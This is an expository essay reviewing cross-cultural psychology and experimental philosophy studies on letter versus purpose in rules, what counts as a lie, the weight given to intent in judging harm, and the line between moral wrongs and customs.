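People who argue about a rule don't always want to match each other's answers, either. In *Can Legal Interpretation Be a Coordination Game?*, Ubertone describes two neighbours with a sick tree between their properties. If nobody pays for its care, it may fall and damage both properties. Each neighbour says that their contract makes the other one pay. Both would gain from agreeing, but each would gain more if they agreed on the reading that makes the other pay. The players in the laboratory had no stake in which answer they matched on, so the game is a better model of a judge with no interest in the outcome than of the parties to the dispute.

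The country results don't obviously fit the argument either. If the letter helps people with different morals to agree, it should appeal most where morals differ most. But in Almeida's eleven countries, people in India and the United States, both very diverse, showed no detectable preference for either letter or purpose, while people in smaller and more homogeneous Finland and Lithuania clearly favoured the letter. This is only a rough comparison of four countries, and ethnic or religious diversity is not a measure of moral disagreement. An effect on individual players in a laboratory game also does not establish why whole populations differ, and Hannikainen and colleagues present the game only as a test of a plausible mechanism.

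Finally, people can coordinate on a rule's letter only if they agree on what it covers. Everyone knows that new shoes are shoes, but people may disagree about whether a bicycle is a vehicle. Almeida's team had this problem with a story about a ban on using phones in a classroom, which they gave to lawyers in four countries. They meant it to be an underinclusive case, in which someone defeats the rule's purpose without breaking its letter. But Dutch and Polish lawyers thought the person had broken the letter too, and American and Finnish lawyers found the wording borderline, so the researchers had to leave the story out of their main analysis.

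## Does the same statement count as a lie everywhere?

As with the classroom phone ban, people can accept a rule against lying and still disagree about what it covers. Definitions of lying usually draw on three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. A standard lie has all three, and a borderline case has only one or two.

In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published eight short stories that cover every combination. Six appear below, in the version that Erut (2021) used in *Lying*, a doctoral dissertation in anthropology.

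| Story | False? | Believed false? | Meant to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moe eats a cake and blames the dog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam thanks his boss's wife for a "terrific party" that nobody enjoyed, and doesn't expect her to believe him | Yes | Yes | No |
| Katerina tells her mother she is sick to avoid a test, and finds out that she really is | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carl, off to buy forbidden ice cream, says he is going by the pharmacy, not knowing that it has moved | Yes | No | Yes |
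| A nurse mixes up two charts and tells a surgeon that the wrong patient has the broken leg | Yes | No | No |
| Johana, asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, says he has been sick for two weeks. He has, but she had a date with him last night | No | No | Yes |

### Which feature counts most?

Coleman and Kay thought that people decide whether something is a lie by comparing it with a prototype, or best example, much as they judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin. Americans rated the stories from 1 (not a lie) to 7 (a lie). Whether the speaker believed the statement affected the ratings most, and whether it was actually false affected them least. *Lying Without Saying Something False?* (Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) lists the rankings that other researchers obtained abroad.

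| Country | Counted most | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Saudi Arabia | Belief | Intent | Falsity |
| Ecuador, Spain | Belief | Falsity | Intent |
| Japan | Falsity | Belief | Intent |
| Indonesia | Falsity | Intent | Belief |

Going by these rankings, Indonesians should see the nurse's mistake as more of a lie than Americans do. The Indonesian word for lying may be part of the reason. Adha, who ran the Indonesian study, notes that an Indonesian dictionary defines *bohong* ("lying") as not matching the actual thing, without mentioning what the speaker believes.

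These rankings are less certain than they appear because, as Erut points out, earlier researchers ranked stories by their average scores without testing whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. Erut and an international team gave the eight stories to 1,307 people in ten countries. They set aside one sample, whose interviewers had translated the stories on the spot, and analysed the other eleven. All three features affected people's judgments in all eleven samples. Intent had the largest effect overall, followed by falsity and then belief, but the three effects were nearly equal in China, Korea, Peru and the United States and clearly unequal in Morocco and Ukraine.

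Two of the earlier contrasts did not replicate. Ecuadorians and Americans ranked the stories in almost the same order, and Japan was the only country where belief counted for more than falsity, the reverse of the earlier Japanese result. Each combination of features also appears in only one story, so a national difference in how people judged Sam's thanks could come from ideas about how to treat a hostess.

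Erut's participants gave falsity more weight when judging whether someone "told a lie" than whether someone "lied". For example, a woman who innocently repeats a false story can be said to have told a lie without lying. Japanese and Korean have no simple way to express this distinction, so a translated question may lead people to focus more on the facts and less on the speaker.

Stories like Katerina's divide people even within one population. Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, gave each of 125 people, most of them native English speakers, one of two such stories. In one, a woman thinks her children swam in a neighbour's pool and tells him they did not. When the speaker's statement was false, 94% of participants called it a lie, compared with 58% when it happened to be true.

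The answers people can choose from can matter even more. In one earlier experiment by Turri and Turri, nearly 80% of people called a dishonest but true statement a lie. In another, where people could answer that the speaker tried to lie but didn't, only 10% called such a statement a lie. Critics object that people don't naturally separate lying from trying to lie, so the extra option pushes them to consider whether the statement was true.

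### True words that deceive

Johana says nothing false, but she leads her new boyfriend to think that she hasn't seen her ex. Linguists use the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without stating it. Most philosophers who define lying hold that a speaker who implies something false misleads without lying.

Ordinary speakers often disagree with them, and in much the same way in different countries. *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?* reports the judgments of 3,660 people in Chile, China, Germany, Israel, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read statements that were literally true but implied something false, and judged whether the speaker had lied and whether the statement was true or false. They called some of the statements lies, and some even false, and the pattern was highly similar across the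 ten countries. This is good evidence that people in these countries draw similar distinctions between deceptive statements. One country could still be a little stricter than another about all of them, like countries A and B in the bicycle example.

Reins and colleagues found a similar result in Russia and the United Kingdom. In one of their stories, Emma has bought a house with an inheritance and doesn't want an acquaintance to know. When asked how she could afford it, she replies, "Well, last year I won the lottery and bought this place!" Both parts of her reply are true. In another version, she says nothing and shows a photograph of herself in front of the house with a giant lottery cheque. Participants in both countries mostly counted both kinds of deception as lies.

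Russians living in Moscow were somewhat less willing than Britons to call a deceptive action without words a lie. But the Moscow participants were mostly psychology students, and their average age was 22, compared with 36 for the Britons. They also found the deceptions less misleading, so they may have seen less deceit in the stories rather than held a narrower idea of lying.

*Not all implicatures can be used to lie* (Thalmann, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared German and Chinese participants, who again largely agreed. Both groups mostly counted it as a lie to say that "some" children failed a test when all did. Neither group generally counted silent actions as lies, whereas Russians and Britons did. This difference could be due to culture, but it could also arise because the two studies used different stories.

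### Why English speakers gave conflicting answers

Studies of English speakers have disagreed just as much because they used different stories. *Are false implicatures lies?* (Weissman and Terkourafi, 2018) tested fifteen statements that were true but deceptive, and the average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale for eleven of them. *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2022) tested fourteen, and ten were rated clearly above the midpoint.

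One reason is how much the stories tell the reader. In one of the stories used by Wiegmann and colleagues, Robert detests the mayor, Ben, and sees a chance to get him into trouble. He tells his friends, "In the hotel bar I saw Ben kissing a woman!" Robert knows that the woman was Ben's wife. The story makes his intent obvious. Wiegmann (2023) tested the effect of such information in *Lying with deceptive implicatures?* and found that 222 native English speakers were significantly more likely to call a deceptive statement a lie when the story spelled out the speaker's intent and the false message.

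Stories that leave the speaker's intent open are a poor test of borderline cases, because readers have to guess the intent and may disagree about what happened rather than about what counts as a lie.

Statements also differ in how firmly they commit the speaker to the false message. Suppose Rebecca asks Dennis whether he is going to a party, and he answers, "I have to work." He can hardly deny later that he told her he wasn't going, because otherwise his words would not answer her question. But suppose a dying woman asks her doctor about her son, who the doctor knows has just been killed. If the doctor says, "He was fine when I saw him yesterday," the answer makes sense even if she infers nothing about how he is today.

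Wiegmann and colleagues asked one group whether each speaker had lied and another group whether the speaker had committed to the false message. Across the fourteen stories, the two sets of ratings were closely correlated (0.87). This fits the idea that commitment turns a misleading statement into a lie, although asking whether a speaker "committed himself to the claim" may be nearly the same as asking whether he lied.

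Ratings differ more between stories than between countries. Reins and colleagues give average ratings from five countries for Johana's answer about her ex-boyfriend, on a scale from 1 to 7. These range from 3.19 in Saudi Arabia to 4.84 in Ecuador, a gap of 1.65 points. The English speakers' averages for the fourteen statements range from 3.14 to 6.51, a gap about twice as wide. 42% of the English speakers used both ends of the scale at least once, so they don't simply divide into strict and lenient people.

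### A false prediction in the Amazon

The clearest cultural difference is over predictions that turn out to be false. *Lying about the future* (Erut, Smith and Barrett, 2023) reports that people in Shuar and Achuar communities in eastern Ecuador count these as lies, even when nobody could have foreseen what made them false. They do not, however, count a promise as a lie if unforeseen events prevent the speaker from keeping it. People in twelve other countries, and Ecuadorians from outside these communities, did not treat false predictions as lies.

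Erut's dissertation describes the stories. In one, a doctor does several tests on a sick girl and tells her parents that she will die of cancer in six months, but she is still alive a year later. In the other, a man promises to attend a meeting across the river, but heavy rain makes the river too high to cross. Among 67 Shuar and Achuar participants, an estimated 90% said the doctor lied and an estimated 30% said the man did. The comparison groups consisted of 1,950 people from online survey panels, and no group had a majority who called the doctor's mistake a lie.

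The two stories differ in more than the kind of statement, so the researchers varied other details:

- **Severity:** a dentist wrongly predicts that a toothache will get worse, and a truck driver promises to take a sick girl to hospital but cannot get through after a storm, and she dies. People were still readier to call the dentist a liar.
- **Group membership:** a Shuar shaman replaces the doctor, and an outsider misses a party. Predictions still drew more "lie" answers than promises.
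- **Expertise:** a villager with no special knowledge says he is sure it will rain tomorrow, and it doesn't. An estimated 96% called this a lie.

The dissertation found no clear overall effect of these three factors, but the published paper lists them among the influences on whether a statement counts as a lie. Neither uses them to explain the gap between predictions and promises.

Erut and colleagues propose an explanation based on beliefs about the future. In Shuar and Achuar tradition, the future is usually hidden, but shamans can see it with the help of hallucinogenic plants, and other people may glimpse it in dreams. Someone who says flatly that a girl will die within six months is therefore claiming to know. If she lives, the speaker didn't know, and under the proposed norm the false claim to knowledge is a lie. Someone who makes a promise is expressing an intention rather than claiming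 to know the future, and that intention can be sincere even if a flood prevents them from keeping the promise.

Erut also considered that Shuar and Achuar people may think nobody can know the future. Any unhedged prediction would then be a lie, even one that came true. Asking people about a correct prediction would help decide between the two explanations, but every prediction in the dissertation's stories turned out false.

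It is also unclear how sincere participants thought the speakers were. In several stories, including versions that described the accuracy of the doctor's tests, most people said that the speaker believed the prediction but had still lied, which seems to conflict with the usual definition of lying. But across the stories, participants tended to see more intention to lie where they saw more lying (a correlation of 0.73), so some may have suspected the speaker was being dishonest.

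### Why one study found agreement and the other a difference

Whether a study finds variation depends partly on which populations it includes. None of Erut and colleagues' thirteen comparison groups treated the false prediction as a lie, so a study of those groups alone would have reported broad agreement, as the ten-country study did. Earlier work by the linguist Eve Danziger also found a difference in a small community. Mopan Maya participants, unlike Americans, counted an honest mistake as a lie, but not a deceptive statement that turned out to be true.

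Whether cultures agree also depends on the kind of case. Shuar and Achuar participants mostly excused the man who missed the meeting, so a study of broken promises alone would have found agreement too. In the ten-country study, the speakers set out to deceive, and participants judged whether they could lie without saying anything false. Shuar and Achuar people, like Danziger's participants, differed from others over speakers who say something false without any obvious wish to deceive.

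People may also disagree about the doctor because they understand the prognosis differently. Someone used to hospital prognoses and weather forecasts may take "six months" as an estimate, even if the doctor doesn't say so, while someone else may take it as a claim to know the future. Translation is a less likely explanation, at least within Ecuador, because the Shuar and Achuar participants and the other Ecuadorians all answered in Spanish, about the same verb, *mentir*. Still, the researchers compared villagers with members of online panels, and the two groups probably differ in schooling and in how often they deal with doctors.

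Testing both kinds of case on both kinds of population would distinguish between these explanations. Erut and colleagues did this for predictions and promises, but not for statements like Johana's, which are true but meant to deceive. Shuar and Achuar people might be less willing than people in the ten countries to call her answer a lie if falsity matters as much to them as it did to Danziger's participants.

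## Does it matter everywhere whether harm was intended?

People often consider intent when they judge whether someone lied. Criminal law also considers it, classifying the same harm as different offences depending on the offender's state of mind. When a driver hits and kills a pedestrian, the death may be murder, manslaughter, a lesser offence or no crime, depending on what the driver wanted and knew. If people in some societies give intent less weight, they will classify such cases differently even when they agree on the facts.

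### Four grades of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, defines four guilty states of mind.

| State of mind | What it means | A driver who kills a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting to cause the result | Aims the car at an enemy |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of causing it | Escapes through a dense crowd, sure that someone will die |
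| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious, unjustified risk | Races down a busy street, aware of the danger |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice | Reads a message and misses a red light |

Under the Model Penal Code, killing purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is negligent homicide, a lesser offence. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts 25 US states whose rules on guilty states of mind show the Code's influence.

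According to the Max Planck Institute's *Subjective imputation for deliberately risky behavior*, legal systems influenced by German doctrine recognize two forms of guilty mind, intent and negligence, rather than four. A German court therefore has to decide which of the two fits the driver who raced down a busy street.

Even legal systems that usually consider intent have some offences that require no guilty state of mind. The Code does not require one for minor "violations", and *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of when intent affects moral judgment, gives further examples, such as selling alcohol to a minor in the United States.

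### A stolen bag and a poisoned well

Psychologists widely assumed that people everywhere judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm, but most of their evidence came from industrialized societies. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption on 322 people in ten societies. Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine, were the two Western societies. The other eight were the Hadza (Tanzania), Himba (Namibia), Karo Batak (Indonesia), Martu (Australia), Shuar (Ecuador), Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea), Tsimane (Bolivia) and villagers on Yasawa Island (Fiji).

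Each participant heard four stories, in which someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took a bag or ate a forbidden food. In some stories, the person acted either deliberately or by accident, for example by mistaking the bag for their own. Other stories did not mention intent but gave the person a reason for or against doing it, such as seeing that the bag held expensive things or nothing of value. The two kinds of story had similar effects, so the researchers combined them into "high" and "low" intent. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved, and what other people would think of the person.

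Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by about 5. The odds ratio was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the forbidden food, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. If half of a group gave the harshest rating to a low-intent act, an odds ratio of 20 would raise that share to about 95% for a high-intent act, while an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise it to only 60%.

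The societies differed a great deal in how much intent mattered.

| Society | Effect of intent, all four violations together |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Storozhnitsa | Largest |
| Hadza, Karo Batak, Martu, Shuar, Sursurunga, Tsimane | Smaller |
| Himba, Yasawa | No significant effect |

The effect of intent varied most between societies for theft. Intent greatly affected judgments of theft and poisoning in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but had little or no effect on them among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans. The effect hardly varied for eating a forbidden food, because intent mattered little in all the societies studied.

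On average, only about 16 people in each society judged the high-intent version of any one violation, and about 16 judged the low-intent version, so a modest effect among the Himba could easily have gone undetected.

The researchers also told participants about a man who hit someone but had a possible excuse. People in virtually every society judged him far less harshly if he hit the person in self-defence, or because he had to get past them to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people also made large allowances for a man with a history of mental illness, and for one who thought he was stopping a fight when the others were only playing. Yasawans made no allowance for either. No society excused a man who hit a weak person because he believed that toughening people up this way was praiseworthy.

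Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society take someone's reasons into account in some way, but that societies differ in how much these reasons matter and for which violations. The evidence from Yasawa for the first claim is weaker than it looks, because anyone at the scene can see a fire or an attacker, so people could excuse the man without thinking about his mind at all. Yasawans did not accept the mistaken rescuer's excuse, which rested only on what he believed.

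In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, Dan Sperber (2016) objected that the researchers never discussed what "moral" meant or whether all ten societies had a matching notion. He also wanted far more ethnographic detail, which he thought would cast doubt on whether the numbers were comparable. He and Baumard had earlier argued that participants may interpret the same experiment differently. Differences in how people use rating scales can't explain everything, though. Yasawans rated self-defence much more leniently than an ordinary attack, so they did vary their ratings when something mattered to them.

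### Accidents and failed attempts in Fiji

Comparing how people judge harmful accidents and failed attempts to cause harm shows whether they mind a bad outcome or a bad intention more. In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019) asked 151 indigenous Fijians (iTaukei) from Yasawa to judge both. They also asked 561 Americans and Canadians and 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors the British brought from India as indentured labourers.

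The table compares each group's ratings of failed attempts and of successful, deliberate violations with its ratings of accidents. The rating scale ran from −2 to +2.

| Group | Failed attempt: badness | Failed attempt: punishment | Deliberate violation: badness | Deliberate violation: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTaukei | 0.20 milder | 0.15 milder | 0.29 harsher | 0.39 harsher |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 harsher | 0.55 harsher | 1.36 harsher | 1.18 harsher |
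| North Americans | 0.50 harsher | 0.46 harsher | 0.66 harsher | 0.40 harsher |

Only the iTaukei judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts. The gap was small, and McNamara and colleagues advise caution about the gap in punishment judgments, which was not statistically significant in a slightly different analysis. The iTaukei judged deliberate violations most harshly, so intent had some effect on their judgments.

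Indo-Fijians are a useful comparison because they live under the same government as the iTaukei and also strongly emphasize family and community. But they weighed intent at least as heavily as the North Americans did, so a communal way of life cannot by itself explain the iTaukei answers.

McNamara and colleagues attribute the difference to a norm against guessing at other people's minds. In parts of the Pacific, Central America and the Arctic, people say that nobody can truly know what someone else is thinking, an idea anthropologists call "opacity of mind". The iTaukei on Yasawa consider a person's thoughts private and improper to discuss, whereas Indo-Fijians have no such norm. The two groups also differed in other ways, as the iTaukei participants fished and gardened in small, isolated villages, while most of the Indo-Fijians lived near a city.

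To test the explanation more directly, the researchers asked another 72 Yasawans to list thoughts that God or their ancestors' spirits would or would not want them to have, and to say whether they could be rewarded or punished for those thoughts. Participants did this before judging a story, and answered the same questions about actions before judging other stories.

Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment after the questions about thoughts than after the questions about actions. Their ratings of accidents did not change significantly. The questions did not significantly change the ratings given by 132 Canadian students.

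McNamara and colleagues infer that Yasawans can judge by intent but are less likely to consider it without a reminder. Another possible explanation is that someone who has just described how God punishes bad thoughts is more willing to condemn a person who had one. This would explain why the reminder made failed attempts seem worse but did not make accidents seem more innocent. A reminder about thoughts that left out reward and punishment would help distinguish the two explanations.

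### Did they believe it was an accident?

The Yasawans may also have doubted that the harm in the stories was accidental. When McNamara and colleagues asked whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident, Yasawans' average answer was almost exactly halfway between the two. The other groups' answers were more than a point closer to "by accident". In the stories, the researchers had said what the person knew, believed or wanted, but participants did not have to believe it. Some Yasawans believe that sorcery can cause illness and death, so they may be used to looking for a hidden intention behind a misfortune.

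If so, they may have seen more intent in the stories rather than given it less weight. Similarly, some Shuar and Achuar participants may have suspected that the mistaken doctor was dishonest.

People may also agree that nobody meant any harm but disagree about whether the person was careless. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, apply this to the poisoned well. In one version, a man puts insecticide in the water because he believes it is safe. People who depend on scarce water may think that nobody should put anything in a shared well, even if they believe it is safe. Participants who think this would see the man as negligent, in the Code's terms, although the researchers meant to describe an innocent mistake.

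### Ignoring intent or distrusting excuses

H. Clark Barrett led the ten-society study, but he and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe later argued against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about mental states. They think people everywhere consider intent in some situations and disregard it in others.

Norms of opacity do not necessarily make people less interested in intentions. Among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, people in legal disputes argue that only God can know why someone committed an offence. But Ku Waru parents and children talk explicitly about lying and deceit much more often than comparable North American families do. Barrett and Saxe therefore suggest that people with such norms may be especially wary of what others say about their own intentions. On this view, an offender gains little by saying "I didn't mean to", even though listeners do consider what the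 offender intended.

According to Barrett and Saxe, intent tends to matter more when the accused is a competent, high-status individual and less when a whole group is responsible. It also matters less for inherently dangerous acts and for some taboos about sex and food. For example, Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* how people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same people carefully distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and doing it on purpose.

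Americans also disregard intent in some situations. Suppose a truck hits a nail that the driver could not have foreseen, and injures a cyclist. People in American experiments held the driver more liable if the truck was carrying dangerous chemicals, and college students held the driver more liable if the trip was for business.

The ten-society data support Barrett and Saxe only in part. The effect of intent varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between violations (0.25), and nearly as much across particular combinations of society and violation (0.23). Barrett and Saxe also cite a much larger variance, 0.64, in how societies judged the four violations. But that figure measures differences in how harshly people judged violations such as theft or poisoning regardless of intent, so it does not show where intent matters. Some societies do seem to give intent less weight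 overall, but a society's overall ranking is a poor predictor of its verdict on a particular case.

Kupfer and colleagues propose that the weight people give to intent varies because they look into intentions when doing so is worth the trouble. Working out what someone meant takes effort and may start an argument, but it helps people choose whom to trust. People who can't choose their neighbours or workmates gain less from it, and under serious threat they may prefer to deter every harm, intended or not. People distracted by a second task still recognize that a harm was accidental but judge it more harshly, which fits the idea that weighing intent takes effort.

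The account is plausible, but it includes so many advantages and drawbacks that it could explain almost any pattern after the fact. Indo-Fijians rely heavily on family networks, for example, but still gave intent a lot of weight. A convincing test would measure factors such as how freely people choose their associates and use them to predict a society's judgments in advance.

### Wrongness, punishment and compensation

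Whether intent matters also depends on what people are asked to judge. In American experiments that Kupfer and colleagues review, people judged how wrong an act was mainly by what the person who did it wanted and believed. When they assigned blame or punishment, they also considered the outcome. If two drivers are equally reckless and only one hits a child, people may think both acted equally wrongly but want a longer sentence for the one who hit the child. Children of four or five already call accidental harm less "naughty" than deliberate harm, but they base punishment on the outcome until about seven.

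A researcher who asked Americans about wrongness and Fijians about punishment could therefore mistake a difference between questions for a difference between cultures. Barrett and colleagues avoided this by asking about badness, punishment and reputation in every society they studied. The three ratings closely tracked one another, so the weak effect of intent in Yasawa and among the Himba was not limited to punishment.

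Judgments of wrongness and punishment diverged more in the Fijian study. Yasawans and North Americans rated deliberate violations almost equally bad (a difference of 0.01 points), but Yasawans wanted 0.69 points more punishment. North Americans rated failed attempts 0.33 points worse than Yasawans did, yet the two groups wanted about the same punishment for them. McNamara and colleagues warn that such direct comparisons may partly reflect how each group uses the scale. Even so, asking only about wrongness or only about punishment would have given a different picture of where these groups disagree.

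Someone can owe compensation for a harm without having done anything wrong. Barrett and Saxe discuss a survey of historical ethnographies in which 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some rule of strict liability, usually for killings. Under such a rule, the penalty or payment is the same whether or not anyone intended the harm. Many of these rules exist to make up for the victim's loss, so they don't necessarily show indifference to intent.

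Enga communities in Papua New Guinea separate compensation from punishment. Their village courts ignore intent when they settle accidents and first offences, and the offender's family and community usually help to pay. Serious and repeat offenders go to the formal courts, which require evidence of intent. American civil law makes a similar distinction between compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss, and punitive damages, which juries can add if the defendant showed "reckless indifference". Ordinary Americans agree that accident victims should receive compensation even if nobody meant any harm.

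### Does it matter why the offender did it?

A person can intend a crime and still have been driven to it by poverty or pressure from others. Earlier research found that people in East and South Asia explain behaviour by a person's circumstances more than Americans do. They often punish as much as Americans or more, even though this focus on circumstances might be expected to make them punish less.

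Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Not That Important Why You Did It* that the explanation of a crime affects East Asian Americans' verdicts less than European Americans'. In one study, 91 European American and 76 East Asian American students read about bad acts, such as stealing a cousin's credit card. They rated how much blame each person deserved, and then whether the person or the situation had caused the act. For each step towards "the person" on a seven-point scale, blame was 0.38 points higher among European Americans and 0.23 points higher among East Asian Americans.

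Two more studies measured punishment as a prison sentence, on an 11-step scale from no punishment to life without parole, and included participants with South and Southeast Asian backgrounds. The link between cause and punishment was again stronger among European Americans (0.20 against 0.14 in one study, 0.27 against 0.13 in the other). In the second of these studies, the groups differed clearly over severe crimes but not significantly over mild ones.

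These results fit the idea that populations give different weight to the same factor, though the factor here is the cause of the behaviour, not intent. The researchers recruited all the participants in the United States, so the results may not hold for people living in Asia. Participants also explained the behaviour after assigning blame or punishment, so some may have chosen an explanation to suit their verdict.

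## Which acts count as wrong, and where do societies draw the line?

People can agree about what someone did and intended, and still disagree about whether it was wrong or what kind of wrong it was. A boy who wears jeans to a school that requires a uniform has broken a rule, but most people would not think this is as bad as hitting a classmate.

### Moral wrongs, customs and private choices

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that even young children sort acts into three groups. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed people in Brazil and the United States using stories of all three kinds.

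| Kind of act | Story | Still wrong where people allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral wrong | A girl wants a swing, so she pushes a boy off it and hurts him | Yes |
| Breach of custom | A boy wears ordinary clothes to a school that requires a uniform | No |
| Private choice | A girl goes for a walk dressed entirely in blue | It was never wrong |

For the test in the last column, a researcher asks whether the act would be all right if someone in authority allowed it, or in a country where people do it all the time. On Turiel's account, children realize the boy on the swing gets hurt whatever the teacher says, but his clothes matter only because the school has a rule about them. He therefore expected moral wrongs to involve harm, rights or justice in every culture, even if particular rules differed.

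The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged this with a study in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar. People there treated a wide range of rules about food, dress and sex roles as binding on everyone, while Americans considered some of them mere customs. One rule forbade widows to eat fish. Turiel and two colleagues replied that people in Bhubaneswar thought fish would stimulate a widow's sexual appetite, and that she would act on it and offend her dead husband's spirit. Both groups may therefore have agreed that it is wrong to hurt a husband, and disagreed only about whether a widow would do so by eating fish.

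### Offensive acts that harm nobody

Haidt and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with stories that would offend people although nobody got hurt:

- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the rags.
- A son promises his dying mother to visit her grave every week, then is too busy to go.
- A family eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister kiss passionately on the mouth in secret.
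- A man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it (adults only).

They interviewed 360 people in Recife, in the poor north-east of Brazil; Porto Alegre, in its richer south; and Philadelphia. In each city, they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children from a higher social class, and the same numbers from a lower one. For one question, they asked people to imagine a country where people often did what the story described and another where they never did, and to say whether both customs were OK or one was bad. The table shows how often, on average across the stories, people said one was bad.

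| City | Adults, higher class | Adults, lower class | Children, higher class | Children, lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 26% | 70% | 82% | 93% |
| Porto Alegre | 29% | 64% | 58% | 86% |
| Philadelphia | 14% | 63% | 25% | 72% |

Among adults, class mattered much more than country. The classes differed by 35 to 49 points within each city, while adults of the same class differed by at most 15 points between cities. When the researchers asked whether anyone should stop or punish the person, 63% of lower-class answers were "yes" in both Recife and Philadelphia, compared with 35% of higher-class answers in Recife and 19% in Philadelphia.

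Haidt later said that judgments varied much more between social classes than between Brazil and the United States, but the children's judgments fit this summary less well. Higher-class children in Recife condemned the acts 57 percentage points more often than higher-class children in Philadelphia. Within Recife, higher-class children condemned them only 11 points less often than lower-class children. On punishment, children in Recife were stricter than children in both other cities, so one of the largest differences was within Brazil.

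Beliefs about harm do not explain the adults' answers. All the groups were about equally likely to mention a victim, and the class gap remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only answers from people who said that the act harmed nobody but that seeing it would bother them. The Philadelphia students said 65% of the acts would bother them but condemned only 14% as wrong everywhere, so they apparently did not consider their disgust a good enough reason to call an act wrong.

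The higher-class and lower-class groups also differed in other ways. The higher-class adults were all university students. The researchers found the lower-class adults outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia, at a night school in Recife, and among the domestic staff of students' families in Porto Alegre. In Philadelphia, the higher-class participants were all white and the lower-class ones all Black. The gap could therefore reflect university life, religion or race as well as money. University life cannot be the whole explanation, because children aged 10 to 12 showed a class gap too.

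The study also found that Turiel's distinction was weaker in some groups. All the lower-class children in Recife said that pushing the boy off the swing was wrong everywhere, and 87% said the same about not wearing the uniform. Some of them may have wanted to show the interviewer that they were good children. Haidt and colleagues had noticed this in a pilot study, so they began each child's interview by explaining that countries can have different customs.

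People's views on whether an act is wrong don't always match their views on whether anyone should stop it. In 14% of answers about the offensive stories, people said the act was wrong everywhere but opposed any interference, and in 12% they called it a matter of custom but wanted someone to stop it. Countries also differ over how to respond. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) found that people everywhere were readier to accept confrontation, avoidance or gossip when the behaviour was worse. But in countries where people disapproved more of physical confrontation and avoidance, they approved more of gossip.

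### Long ago, far away, or with permission

Even acts that plainly harm someone may not pass Turiel's test as clearly as the swing story suggests. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read 237 adults seven stories about acts that included stealing a stranger's money, beating a wife without provocation, cheating in a market and rape. The participants were Californians and people from six of the societies in the ten-society study of intent, including Yasawa and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa.

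Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that a local authority had said it was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society. If people regard moral rules as universal, none of these changes should affect their ratings.

In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly if they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and in the other three the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Judgments softened most in Storozhnitsa, where time, distance and authority all had strong effects, and least on Yasawa, where only time and distance had a clear effect. Californians were in the middle. Even when people judged the acts less harshly, they generally still considered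 them bad.

The study's design made some softening likely in any case. Fessler and colleagues analysed only acts that a participant had first rated "bad" or "extremely bad". Someone who starts at the bottom of a scale can only stay there or move up, so careless answers would also look like leniency. Participants also rated the same act four times, which may have suggested that the new details ought to matter. But careless answers would not easily explain why Yasawans responded to time and distance but hardly to authority.

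Participants may also have understood "how bad was it there?" as a question about what people there would think. Fessler and colleagues could not rule this out, but doubted it because judgments softened much more for some stories than for others. Cheating in the market, for example, was among the acts that time, distance and authority affected least for the Shuar and the Ukrainians, and most for Yasawans and Californians. This variation is only partial evidence against that reading, because people could easily believe that their ancestors tolerated cheats but not thieves.

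A similar doubt applies to studies of whether people think moral questions have a correct answer. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues told Americans about a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by, and about two people who judge the act, the first considering it wrong and the second permissible. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when both were American, 4.4 when the second came from an isolated Amazonian culture, and 3.2 when the second was an alien.

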